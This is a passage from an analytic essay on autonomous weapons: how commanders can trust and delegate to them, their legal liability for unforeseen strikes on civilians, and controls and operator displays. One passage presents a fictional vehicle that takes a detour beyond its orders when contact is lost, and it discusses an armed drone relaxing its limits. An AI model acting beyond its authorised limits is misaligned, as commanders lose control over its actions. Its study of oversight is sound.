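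These answers call for three kinds of knowledge that a single commander can use together. She can learn from the test record whether the drone works in places like those where it was tested. Understanding the reasons for the drone's behavior helps her judge whether the town is such a place, and a handler may notice on the day that the drone is behaving oddly. Those reasons matter most in the move from desert to town, because the test record and the handler's experience both come from the desert.

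### Two kinds of trust

The ethicist Heather Roff and the philosopher David Danks drew a related distinction in *"Trust but Verify"* (2018). Trust can rest on expected performance, as when a soldier trusts a rifle that has fired reliably before, or on knowing someone's values, beliefs and dispositions, as when soldiers trust close comrades. They argued that expected performance will not be enough for a truly autonomous weapon, because its behaviour in the changing conditions of war will not be predictable enough. Soldiers would need the deeper kind of trust, but the usual ways of buying, training with and deploying weapons give them no way to develop it. A unit that receives a finished weapon shortly before using it has had no chance to learn the weapon's dispositions, if it has any.

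The town example shows why the deeper kind is worth having. Suppose that in desert trials the drone always held its fire when people stood near the target. A soldier who did the same because he cared about civilians would still care about them in the town, and his commander could rely on that even if neither of them had been there before. The drone, however, may have learned only to hold its fire when it detects upright shapes against sand. In a crowded market it might not detect that pattern, and it could then fire despite the people near the target.

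Wood counts Roff and Danks among the writers who treat trust too simply. He follows research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use the word to mean that something is capable, reliable, ethical or sincere. The first two meanings concern performance, and the last two are moral. A weapon that guides munitions into vehicles without ever checking for civilians may deserve trust for its performance but not for its ethics. Another weapon may strike less reliably because its designers made it hold back.

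He believes that an opaque weapon could earn every kind of trust except perhaps trust in its sincerity. If it always shows restraint when targets are unclear, he thinks people might reasonably call it ethical, though he admits the word is awkward for a machine. But the evidence of that restraint would come from tests and would have the same weakness as the rest of the test record. Roff and Danks therefore have the stronger argument when a commander sends the weapon somewhere new.

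### Can a commander delegate to a weapon as to a lieutenant?

Armed forces already work with subordinates whose actions nobody can fully predict. They do this through mission command, which goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army and is now NATO's overarching command philosophy. The commander states the purpose of the mission, the result she wants and the risks she will accept, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. If this works with human subordinates, it may also work with autonomous weapons.

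Hepworth and colleagues want to replace the idea of meaningful human control, which they associate with close supervision, with "meaningful human command". They propose that designers and soldiers shape the machine's choices in advance, using constraints and preferences drawn from the same law, ethics and doctrine that guide the commander. The commander would also need realistic training with the machine to learn its limits, but would not have to predict everything it will do, since that may be impossible.

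They adopt an earlier assessment of which principles of mission command suit machines. Competence and the acceptance of risk apply to machines. Shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative (acting independently within the commander's intent) apply only in some circumstances. Mutual trust does not apply, because any confidence runs only from the commander to the machine.

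Hepworth and colleagues' main illustration is a fictional unarmed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and orders it to notify her with a recommendation if a change of route will add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. When contact returns, the commander approves the decision. They present this as mission command working as it should.

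Going beyond instructions is much more worrying when the vehicle is armed. An ambulance that does so arrives a little late by a different road, but an armed drone that relaxed its limits when it lost contact might attack outside the area its commander had chosen. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is meant to prevent such attacks. Mission command values subordinates who depart from the letter of an order to serve its purpose, but the directive leaves a weapon little room to do that.

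A lieutenant also brings knowledge that nobody thought to put in the order. In the gun-truck case, he would know what a plumber's van looks like without being told. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon that fires a rocket-propelled grenade at a house where it predicts snipers and kills ten civilians. Its programmers had not included the fact that at patrol times the sun glares off a nearby glass building and spoils the view of the street. Soldiers who had fought in the area would have known that this made the house an unlikely position for a sniper.

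When a lieutenant makes a mistake, the commander can ask him what he was thinking. Boothby grants that people are fallible, and probably more so as war speeds up, but points out that others can identify, understand, and learn from their errors. With an AI system, it may be impossible to find out quickly, or at all, what went wrong. Until someone does, the commander cannot tell whether the next drone will make the same mistake.

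A commander therefore has to delegate more narrowly to a weapon than to a person. She can leave the route, altitude and timing to the drone, but she has to spell out things she would leave unsaid to a lieutenant, such as what counts as a target and when to give up. To do that, she has to know more about how the weapon works than most commanders know about how their subordinates think, and she has to get most of that knowledge from other people.

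### Knowledge at second hand

A brigade commander is unlikely to have seen the drone trained or tested, or to have read its code. Developers know what data they trained it on, and testers know where it failed. Lawyers carry out the weapon review, the legal check done before a new weapon is used, and decide which uses are acceptable. Integrators connect the drone to the brigade's radios, maps and sensors. Trainers teach the operators, who may become handlers in Wood's sense. He notes that Directive 3000.09 calls for "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of AI but does not explore how they should get it.

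Boothby thinks commanders may assume that the systems their state issues to them are lawful, within any limits set out in the weapon review or in the concept-of-use document, which describes how the force means to employ the weapon. This division of work makes sense, because no officer could repeat the tests of every weapon in a brigade. But it depends on the limits reaching the commander intact. Suppose the testers report a 41% error rate in market streets, and the lawyers approve the drone for towns "except where civilian traffic is dense". A trainer shortens this to "approved for urban use", and the commander takes it to mean that the drone works in towns. Nobody has lied to her, but she doesn't know about the exception for dense civilian traffic.

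A weapon review covers only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. If those change, Boothby says, the force needs further legal advice. Moving the drone from desert to town is such a change, and the commander is likely to notice it before the reviewers, who may be thousands of miles away. She can alert them only if she knows what conditions the tests covered. Those conditions may be the most important part of the test report to pass on to her.

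She also needs to know which mistakes the weapon makes and what triggers them, in terms that a soldier on the ground can check. A patrol can look down the street and report back if the warning is "do not use it near vans carrying pipes or ladders", but "reduced accuracy in cluttered scenes" is too vague to check. She needs to know what has changed since her unit last used the weapon, including its software, whom she can call at short notice, and whether the weapon will warn its operator when it isn't working as designed. Boothby wants testers to check whether it gives that warning for every cause, from enemy hacking to a misreading of the task. Even a perfect warning system would not have helped with the pipes, though, because the drone was working as it had learned to.

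Integrators know how the linked systems work together, and they may be the only people who do. Boothby asks whether several linked AI systems can produce a result that nobody can explain, even if people can explain each system separately. In the town, one program might pick out suspicious streets, another might rank the vehicles in them, and the drone might attack the top-ranked vehicle. The commander could not learn from separate test reports how often the three go wrong together, so somebody has to test the combination her brigade will use.

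Some experts would like to reduce all this to a grade. Holland Michel's 2020 study recommended standard measures of predictability and understandability, according to a summary titled *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*. Boothby suggests that states may need to set trustworthiness thresholds for different uses, and imagines a zero-to-ten scale on which a decision to use nuclear weapons would require a ten. Grades could help a ministry decide what to buy, but they would help the brigade commander less, because a drone that scored eight overall might still attack the plumber.

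Boothby also says that testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system perform badly. They are unlikely ever to have one. Holland Michel, quoted in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, speaks of failure points that nobody could have anticipated with existing tests. Troops will be the first to see some flaws. If one platoon sees its drone circling a van full of pipes, every other unit with the same software needs to hear about it before its next launch.

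## What is a commander answerable for when the weapon does something unexpected?

Some of a weapon's flaws are discovered only when it hits something it should not have. Suppose an army has an autonomous drone that hunts mobile rocket launchers. A brigade commander sends it over a town, within the limits the army's lawyers approved, and it destroys a school full of children. Nobody had foreseen this, and at first nobody knows why it happened. A week later the commander, who knows about the strike, sends out another drone of the same type, and it destroys a second school.

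The commander may have to answer for these strikes in four ways. She may have failed to take the precautions that the law of armed conflict requires in an attack. She may have committed a war crime herself. She may be criminally liable for a crime her subordinates committed, which lawyers call command responsibility. Or her own armed forces may discipline her. Each route has a different mental element (what she must have known, intended or neglected), and one of the routes is hard to apply to a machine.

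### Four routes to the commander

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as possible. Commanders must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but supports many of its provisions, according to *Command Responsibility*, a 2021 article that Miller wrote as a US Army lawyer.

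Article 57 requires care, so a commander can breach it without wishing anyone harm. It applies readily to autonomous weapons, because the weapon is one of the means she chooses. But failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, as the SIPRI study *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) points out. A prosecutor could at most use the failure as evidence that she meant to hit civilians. Her state may still be responsible for the breach under international law.

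Direct liability for a war crime requires a more culpable state of mind, which the two main treaties define differently. Under the protocol, a person must attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. International tribunals have taken "wilfully" to include recklessness, which means knowingly running an unjustifiable risk, but not negligence. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires an intentional attack, even if no one dies. Its general rule, Article 30, covers people who mean to cause a result or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Many scholars conclude that recklessness is not enough. Others would include *dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental European law in which someone foresees a likely harm and accepts it. A commander who recklessly risks civilian lives could therefore be guilty under the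 protocol but not under the Rome Statute.

The weapon seems to fit this route much as a bomb does, because the commander is the one who attacks. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo cites a doubt raised by another international lawyer, Paola Gaeta. Gaeta thinks it is unclear whether hitting a school would be the commander's act at all if the drone hit it because it failed.

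Command responsibility is set out in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I and Article 28 of the Rome Statute. A commander is criminally liable if she knew, or should have known, that her subordinates were committing or about to commit crimes, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked for information that had put the commander on notice. Under the Rome Statute, the test is whether she would have found out had she been doing her job properly. Both tests are easier to prove than intent, so people who worry that nobody will answer for autonomous weapons often turn to command responsibility.

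The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to a drone because a drone is a weapon, not a subordinate. It has no intent or knowledge, so it cannot commit a crime, and nobody can punish it. Governments at the UN talks agreed in 2019 that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Bo and colleagues report that some scholars still compare the weapon to a subordinate. Two of these scholars, Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, suggest that a commander has effective control of a weapon if she can monitor it constantly, correct its instructions and shut it down. These are sound conditions for using a weapon, but meeting them does not make a malfunction a crime. The doctrine does apply to the people under her command. If she ignores reports that her operator is planning to attack a school with the drone, and he then does so, she can be liable for his crime.

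Military discipline can cover more conduct than any of these, because an armed force may punish plain carelessness with a reprimand, the loss of a command or a court martial. The mental element required varies by country. The US Manual for Courts-Martial defines simple negligence as a lack of the care a reasonably careful person would have shown in similar circumstances. Discipline suits cases involving autonomous weapons well because it concerns how the officer did her job with the equipment she had. It probably matters more to American officers than the ICC does, because the United States has not joined the Rome Statute.

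### How much must she have foreseen?

A criminal court cannot convict a commander for weapon behaviour that nobody could have foreseen because, according to Bo and colleagues, intent and knowledge both require some ability to foresee the result. The hard cases are those in which the commander didn't foresee the behaviour but should have.

Lawyers disagree about how much a commander has to find out about a weapon. Some argue that she needs more technical knowledge when the weapon is complex. Experts whom SIPRI consulted thought it enough to know what effects the weapon would have in the particular attack. She may assume that developers and testers worked in good faith. But Miller, drawing on a textbook by Corn, Chris Jenks and three other military lawyers, says that commanders must seek out reasonably available information and may not rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable.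 Buchan and Tsagourias would call a commander negligent if she knew of an update that made the weapon more accurate and didn't install it. If she uses the weapon in conditions that the manual rules out, a prosecutor can treat that as evidence of what she knew or intended.

The risk she foresaw may also be more or less specific. Before the second strike, the commander might believe any of these things:

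- Any weapon can go wrong.
- This drone sometimes mistakes civilian buildings in towns for rocket launchers.
- This drone mistakes the metal slide in a playground for a launch rail.

A commander could sensibly be held liable once she knows enough about a risk to do something about it. If she knows that the drone sometimes mistakes buildings in towns for launchers, she can keep it away from schools or have an operator approve each target, even if she has never heard of the slides. Requiring her to know about the slides would leave hardly anyone liable, because an army that knew about them would correct the software. But if the vaguest belief were enough, every commander would be at fault whenever any weapon failed. Governments have not agreed on how much a commander must know. Bo and colleagues urge them to separate the accidents that people should have foreseen from those they could not have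 foreseen.

A known error rate also complicates the question of what a commander knew. Suppose one mission in a hundred ends in a wrongful strike, and the army flies 300 missions. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The general who approves the campaign can be almost certain that it will kill people it shouldn't, but the commander who orders any one mission faces a risk of 1%, which is far from knowing that harm "will occur". A trial normally concerns a particular attack, and the general is the officer furthest from it. The 1% risk still matters when the commander chooses her precautions and judges whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain.

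Some weapons could keep learning in the field and stop behaving as they did in tests, which would make their effects harder to foresee. Bo and colleagues report that several governments have said they would never deploy such weapons. Bo and colleagues add that if a weapon's design prevents its users from foreseeing its effects at all, fielding it may have been unlawful in the first place. A commander who knew that a weapon was unpredictable when she chose it could then hardly cite its unpredictability to excuse a strike.

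### The two schools

The table applies the four routes to the commander. The assumptions are that she followed the manual and checked the area before the first strike, and that before the second she changed nothing and did not know what had caused the first.

| Route | First school | Second school |
|---|---|---|
| **Precautions (Article 57)** | No breach | Probable breach |
| **Direct criminal liability** | None | Possible where recklessness is enough; unlikely at the ICC |
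| **Command responsibility** | None, because no subordinate committed a crime | None for her own order, but her superior may be liable if the order was a crime |
| **Military discipline** | Unlikely | Likely |

Miller compares a first failure of this kind to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray and hits a civilian building. The commander relied reasonably on a tested weapon, so the strike is a tragedy but probably not a violation. He argues that only the first failure can be truly unforeseeable. After it, the commander has to report the incident, have someone with the right expertise investigate it, and act to prevent another. If the investigators cannot find the cause, Miller thinks commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. He quotes Michael Meier, a senior civilian adviser to the US Army on the law of war, who says the key question is "whether the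 commander's confidence in the system is reasonable".

By the second strike her confidence was no longer reasonable, at least in a town. She could have kept the drones away from schools or sent helicopters. But if the launchers were firing on a crowded shelter and only the drone could reach them in time, sending it might still be lawful, provided she took whatever precautions she had time for.

It is less clear whether she committed a crime. Suppose drones of this type had flown 80 missions before one hit the first school. One failure in 80 suggests a risk of just over 1%, though the true rate is very uncertain with so few missions. She knowingly took that risk, and a court that can convict for recklessness would have to decide whether she had a good reason. At the ICC, the prosecutor would normally have to prove that she meant to hit the school or knew that the drone would. Proving knowledge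 would be much easier if investigators had already told her about the slides and she sent the drone to attack around a playground that had one. She would then have been practically certain of the result, and could be guilty under either treaty.

Miller goes further, citing the articles on command responsibility to argue that a commander who fails to investigate and keeps using a faulty weapon could be criminally liable. This stretches the doctrine, because those articles concern crimes and other breaches by a commander's forces, and Miller accepts that the first strike was probably neither. A prosecutor would have a better case against the commander for ordering the second strike.

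The general above her could be liable under command responsibility if he knew about the first school and let her carry on, but only if her order was a crime. If a court finds that she was merely negligent, she has committed no war crime for which he could be liable. A prosecutor can therefore use the lower "should have known" standard against a superior only if a subordinate has met the higher standard required for the crime itself.

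It can also be unclear which failure counts as the "first". If the second strike came from another brigade whose commander had never heard of the first, it was the army's second failure but her first. Miller would then look up the chain of command, where an officer may face discipline for not teaching subordinates what the weapon could not do. Enemy jamming, which has nothing to do with slides, might instead have sent the second drone astray, and the first strike would have given little warning of that. A flaw shared by a whole fleet could also cause many "first" failures on the same day.

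### Is there an accountability gap?

Kraska (2021), who teaches at the US Naval War College, argues in *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* that the commander is always directly and individually accountable for every means of warfare used, including AI weapons. The commander answers to superiors and civilian leaders, who can impose political, institutional and legal sanctions, including those in the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. Kraska denies that there is an "accountability gap", the term many lawyers use for the possibility that a weapon might do something that would be a crime if a person had intended it, yet nobody would be responsible.

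Gerald Mako of Cambridge University takes the opposite view in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026). He argues that command responsibility assumes control over human subordinates and fails when applied to autonomous weapons. Later in the article, he calls command responsibility a key mechanism for holding commanders to account if they deploy a weapon whose serious defects they should have known about. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the commander's fault lies in deploying the weapon. In that case, she is answering for her own decision, and the doctrine about subordinates adds little.

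Kraska and his critics disagree partly because they mean different things by accountability. In the case of the first school, the commander is accountable in Kraska's sense because she has to explain herself to her superiors, but the critics see an accountability gap because she has committed no crime. Both descriptions are accurate. The two sides still disagree about whether discipline is an adequate substitute for a criminal trial when a commander has been careless.

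What a commander is answerable for depends on how willing armed forces are to investigate and punish their own officers. Bo and colleagues found that states mostly conduct such investigations internally, choose their own methods and rarely share details. Bo quotes a study by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan of how responsibility for mistaken strikes gets lost. The officer who estimated the casualties may feel that the commander demanded an unrealistic figure, while the commander believes she acted on good intelligence, so neither feels to blame. Kraska is right that superiors have the power to hold a commander to account, but they may not use it.

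The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller accepts that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap but denies that the gap is unique to them. In a 2023 article, to which Bo's is a reply, he points out that criminal law already excuses a soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank, or whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller thinks the gap should worry people only if it is larger than the one that exists with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because he thinks the machines will misidentify fewer targets.

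Heller's argument excuses the commander for the attack on the first school, which is legally much like a missile going astray, but not for the attack on the second. Heller says the soldier with the missile is innocent as long as he "did not suspect that it might malfunction", and after the first school the commander had good reason to suspect that the weapon might.

Bo replies that nobody can measure the two gaps, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. She also argues that people and machines make many of their errors together. For example, someone labels the training data badly, an engineer chooses a threshold, and a hurried operator approves the result. She grants that courts have rarely punished mistakes in war, but sees AI as an opportunity to correct this. If the figures existed, Heller's comparison would still help a government choose between a drone and a platoon.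 But even favourable figures would show only that fewer people die by mistake. The families of those killed would be no more likely to see anyone held responsible.

### Treating the weapon as a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose that judges close the accountability gap by adapting existing doctrines. They write mainly about decision-support systems, which recommend targets to people. Israel has used two such systems, Lavender and Gospel, in Gaza. Courts would treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate". A commander would have to ensure that it was properly designed, tested and monitored, much as she must train and supervise her soldiers, and she would be liable if she should have known that it would cause violations. Courts would punish only people, not the AI system, but developers and procurement officers could also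 count as commanders.

They also propose treating the system as a "digital co-perpetrator", so that people who knowingly helped put a dangerous system to use could be liable as accessories. They model this on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to crimes committed in an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges convicted him because he had knowingly made a significant contribution to the group that committed the crimes.

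Neither idea would change the outcome for the first school, because nobody knew or should have known of the flaw. For the second, the "digital subordinate" idea would make a large difference, because the commander could then be guilty of a war crime through negligence alone. The main objection is that the drone's strike would still lack the intent that makes an attack on civilians a crime, so she would be convicted of failing to prevent a crime that nobody committed. The Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and a defence lawyer would argue that treating a drone as a subordinate does exactly that. The Katanga case is an awkward precedent too, because the fighters Katanga helped were people with a criminal purpose of their own.

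Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which would make a commander guilty no matter how careful she had been. They argue that it abandons the principle that serious crimes require moral fault, and that it would need a new treaty that governments are unlikely to accept.

Some of the cases Scharf and Bazzy discuss do not need new doctrine. They recount press reports that in late 2023 Israel used an experimental AI tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, from his phone calls. Officers approved a strike on the area despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. Because the officers had been warned about the buildings, the existing rule against excessive civilian harm applied to their decision however they had found Biari, although Scharf and Bazzy see the case as an example of AI complicating accountability.

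### How liability affects the decision to use a weapon

A commander who expects to answer for a weapon's mistakes has a reason to be cautious, but too much liability could make her refuse a weapon that her force needs. In the invented example, a wrongful strike subtracted 300 points. The piloted drone was worth 6.7 points a mission and an autonomous drone with a wrongful-strike rate of 0.5% was worth 7.5, so the autonomous drone was the better choice for the force.

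Now suppose the commander also considers her own risk of punishment. Punishment for a wrongful strike would be as bad for her as losing 1,000 points, and p is the probability that a wrongful strike leads to punishment. To her, the autonomous drone is worth 7.5 − 5p, and the piloted drone, with its wrongful-strike rate of 0.1%, is worth 6.7 − p. She will choose the autonomous drone only if p is below 0.2. Under strict liability p is 1, so the values are 2.5 and 5.7, and she chooses the piloted drone even though the autonomous one is the better weapon.

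Weak accountability has the opposite effect. Suppose nobody will ever punish the commander, and she counts only the harm to her own side, which makes up 100 of the 300 points of harm from a wrongful strike. An autonomous drone with a wrongful-strike rate of 1% has a true value of 9 − 3 = 6, so she ought to send the piloted drone. But by her count the autonomous drone is worth 9 − 1 = 8 and the piloted one 6.9, so she sends the autonomous one.

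In principle, liability for fault avoids both results. If superiors punish a commander only when she neglected precautions, she can bring p close to zero by taking them, and then use the drone without fear. This works only if investigators can tell careful officers from careless ones. Miller thinks investigators will need AI whose decisions they can reconstruct, and without it even a careful commander may expect to be blamed.

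The rule must also cover what a commander should have known. If only actual knowledge counted, asking why the drone hit the school would expose her to prosecution, so she would be safer not asking. Scharf and Bazzy argue that their accessory liability would remove this incentive to stay ignorant, but they base it mainly on knowing contributions, so some of the incentive would remain. Their negligence standard for commanders deals with it better.

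The wrong person can also be held liable. Madeleine Clare Elish studied how people assigned blame after aviation accidents and found that responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Bo sees a similar tendency in some accidents involving self-driving cars.

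An operator watching twenty drones could end up in the same position. He did not choose the weapon, the town or the number of drones. He may have had two seconds to notice one turning towards a school, and automation bias may have kept him from noticing at all. It is unsettled whether failing to stop an attack can itself be a war crime, but Bo expects prosecutors to rely more on failures of supervision as people's role shrinks to watching. If the operator takes the blame, the commander has less reason to keep the drones out of the town, and the operator can do little to prevent such an attack, however careful he is.

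Israel's use of Lavender raises the same problem, although people made the final decision. According to press accounts cited by Bo and by Scharf and Bazzy, analysts often spent about 20 seconds on each person the system had marked, mainly checking that the target was male. Scharf and Bazzy argue that punishing only the analysts would not change the review procedure, and that the commanders who authorised it must also be held responsible.

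None of this establishes which effect is strongest in practice. The Lieber Institute article warns that a void of responsibility "may promote imprudent use", and Scharf and Bazzy expect a negligence standard to encourage more responsible deployment. Both predictions are plausible, but neither work measures how commanders respond to a change in liability. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had yet faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system, so commanders had no verdicts to respond to. For now, an officer deciding whether to launch probably has more reason to think about her superiors than about a court in The Hague. How cautious that makes her depends on whether they would punish her more severely for a wrongful strike or for a failed mission.

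## Which controls and displays let people rely on a weapon appropriately?

Before launch, a commander who has to answer for a weapon's mistakes can try to prevent them by restricting what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. After launch, an operator can watch the weapon and stop it if the display shows a problem in time for him to act. Such controls may make it safe to use a weapon the commander would never trust without them.

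### Limits set before launch

The UNIDIR study *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes three kinds of control that diplomats now widely accept: control over the weapon's settings, over where people use it, and over the weapon while it is running. Limits on settings and place reduce what the commander has to predict.

If a weapon may attack only one type of target, the commander need not predict how it would treat anything else, as long as it can tell that type from whatever else is around. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), which the former US deputy defense secretary Robert Work wrote for the Center for a New American Security, gives a good example. CAPTOR was an American deep-water mine that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships,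 there was nothing civilian at that depth, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were. The gun-truck drone also had only one type of target, but it was sent to a town full of vans that its software could confuse with gun trucks.

If a weapon is confined to an area, the commander needs to know only what is inside it. She can often make that area smaller if the weapon arrives sooner. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s flew towards a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched the water the ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at speed v for time t can be anywhere in a circle of area π(vt)². At 30 knots, that area is about 314 square nautical miles after 20 minutes and about 1,257 after 40. Halving the flight time therefore reduces by three-quarters the area in which the commander has to worry about ferries and fishing boats.

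A limit on duration also reduces the chance that the area will change during the mission. Suppose a civilian vehicle has a 5% chance of entering an empty valley in any ten minutes. The commander can be 95% confident that the valley will stay empty for a ten-minute mission, but only about 54% confident (0.95¹²) for a two-hour mission.

A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage if the commander's prediction is wrong, though it doesn't make any single attack easier to predict. If the drone must report after its first attack, the commander can look at the result before allowing a second.

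The US has required a limit on the area in which an autonomous weapon operates only since 2023. Scharre (2023) notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 mentioned only time, while the 2023 version rules out weapons "unbounded in time and geography". The directive does not specify how large an area or how long a search is acceptable, so commanders and reviewers have to decide that for each weapon.

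### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air-defence units have long worked under standing orders that limit what they may shoot at. Suppose a battery's radar shows 20 aircraft. The crew has identified 15 as friendly and two as hostile, and cannot identify the other three.

| Order | What the crew may fire at | Aircraft at risk | What the commander must be confident of |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons free** | Anything not identified as friendly | 5 | No friendly or civilian aircraft is among the unidentified ones |
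| **Weapons tight** | Only aircraft identified as hostile | 2 | The system does not label friendly or civilian aircraft as hostile |
| **Weapons hold** | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | 0 for now | The crew can recognise a real attack on itself |

If one of the three unidentified aircraft is a bomber, a stricter order such as "weapons tight" lets it come closer. A commander might therefore order "weapons free" when she knows that no friendly or civilian aircraft are flying, and "weapons tight" when an air corridor opens.

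These orders also depend on targets being identified correctly. "Weapons tight" cannot protect an airliner that a crew believes is hostile. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, after the ship's crew mistook the airliner for a fighter.

### What the operator needs to see

Puscas blames the Vincennes disaster partly on a badly designed display, which made the airliner seem to be descending towards the ship when it was moving away. The crew also trusted the ship's Aegis combat system too much to question its identification. CNAS emphasises that the commanders were overloaded by dealing with enemy aircraft and gunboats at the same time, and suggests that more automation to combine the data might have prevented the mistake. Both accounts can be true, since a confusing display does most harm when nobody has time to question it. But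 more automation would help only if it produced the right answer, because a crew that trusts the system too much will accept a wrong one.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and displays and controls that trained operators can readily understand and that give "transparent feedback on system status". The department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) called for "traceable" feedback. If a weapon needs senior approval, Pentagon officials must verify that it meets the 2023 requirements before it enters service. The directive does not specify how many weapons one operator may watch or how many seconds the operator must have to intervene.

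Puscas warns that designers may take "readily understandable" to mean simple. A green light labelled "target confirmed" is simple, but the operator may also need to know whether the drone is waiting for approval or already attacking, how many missiles it has left and when it last received a command. Many experts in the design of such systems argue that a tidy screen only hides complexity. Designers do better when they find out what operators are trying to do. In studies of reconnaissance drones, operators wanted to "fly the camera" rather than the aircraft, so designers built controls for pointing the camera and removed direct control of the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw.

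A display can also warn the operator when the weapon's identification of a target is uncertain. Puscas considers a screen that reports an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target, and asks whether that is enough to attack and what the other 13% means. The second answer can change the decision under the scores from the earlier invented example, 10 points for a destroyed target and −300 for a wrongful strike. If the other 13% are civilian vehicles, the attack scores 0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 300 = −30.3 points on average, and the probability of a legitimate target would have to be above about 97% to justify attacking. If the other 13% are rocks and burnt-out wrecks, the same attack averages 8.7 points. The operator therefore needs to know what else the object might be, as well as the probability that it is a target.

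Such warnings also miss mistakes that the weapon makes confidently, as when the gun-truck drone reports 99% for a plumber's van.

### Performance, process and purpose

No display can make a complicated weapon completely understandable. Lee and See argued that people use trust to decide how far to rely on automation when fully understanding it is impractical. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department's research arm, summarises the three bases they identified for that trust. Performance is how consistently the system works well, both now and in the past. Process is whether its methods suit the task and the situation. Purpose is whether people are using it as its designers intended.

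A drone's display could show something about each of these.

| Basis of trust | What the display could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance** | Past results in similar conditions, and any current faults | The "similar" conditions differ in a way nobody has noticed |
| **Process** | The features that made the drone choose this vehicle | The explanation is wrong, or too long to read in time |
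| **Purpose** | The targets and places the army approved, with an alert when the drone leaves them | Someone has entered the approval incorrectly or left out an exception |

Information about a weapon's purpose is probably the easiest to provide and may be the most useful in an unfamiliar place. An alert reading "tested only in desert" would have warned the commander about the gun-truck drone before anyone discovered the problem with pipes, whereas a record of 99 good attacks in 100 would have encouraged her to send it.

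Lee and See also pointed out that reliance is often a matter of degree. An operator who doubts the drone near a market should have an option between leaving it alone and shutting it down. For example, he could set it to require approval before each attack there but operate on its own along the open road.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed three levels of information that a machine should give its operator. They built on an older theory of situation awareness, which holds that people first notice what is around them, then understand it, and then foresee what will happen next. For the gun-truck drone, the levels might look like this:

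1. What it is doing: "Attacking the vehicle at the crossroads."
2. Why: "Warm engine with a long object behind the cab."
3. What it expects: "Impact in 20 seconds. 87% likely to be a gun truck. Unsure whether people are nearby."

Bhaskara notes that Chen and colleagues did not think operators always need all three kinds of information. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected result.

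Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested these levels on people directing simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with more information in some blocks than in others. The agent was wrong in three out of eight missions because it did not account for outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted.

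When the display showed only the basic plan, participants accepted correct recommendations about 76% of the time, judging from Bhaskara's figures. Adding the agent's reasoning raised the rate to 87%. Also showing the agent's uncertainty, for example about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, raised it only to 89%. Participants did not take longer to respond or report a heavier workload. Mercado and colleagues found that trust increased with transparency, though according to Bhaskara this happened only when the display included uncertainty.

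Other experiments gave less consistent results. In one, participants watched a robot that accompanied an infantry squad, and their trust rose when they saw its reasoning but not when they also saw its uncertainty. Their awareness of the situation improved when the display added predicted outcomes, but the improvement disappeared when it also showed uncertainty. In another experiment, participants guided a convoy and received a warning of dense fog on the route. Some also learned that the report was an hour old, which was accurate and relevant but seems to have left them unsure what to do. In that line of research, extra information sometimes made performance worse. *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Agent Transparency* (2016), however, reported that people using displays based on Chen's levels performed better and matched their trust more closely to what the machine could do.

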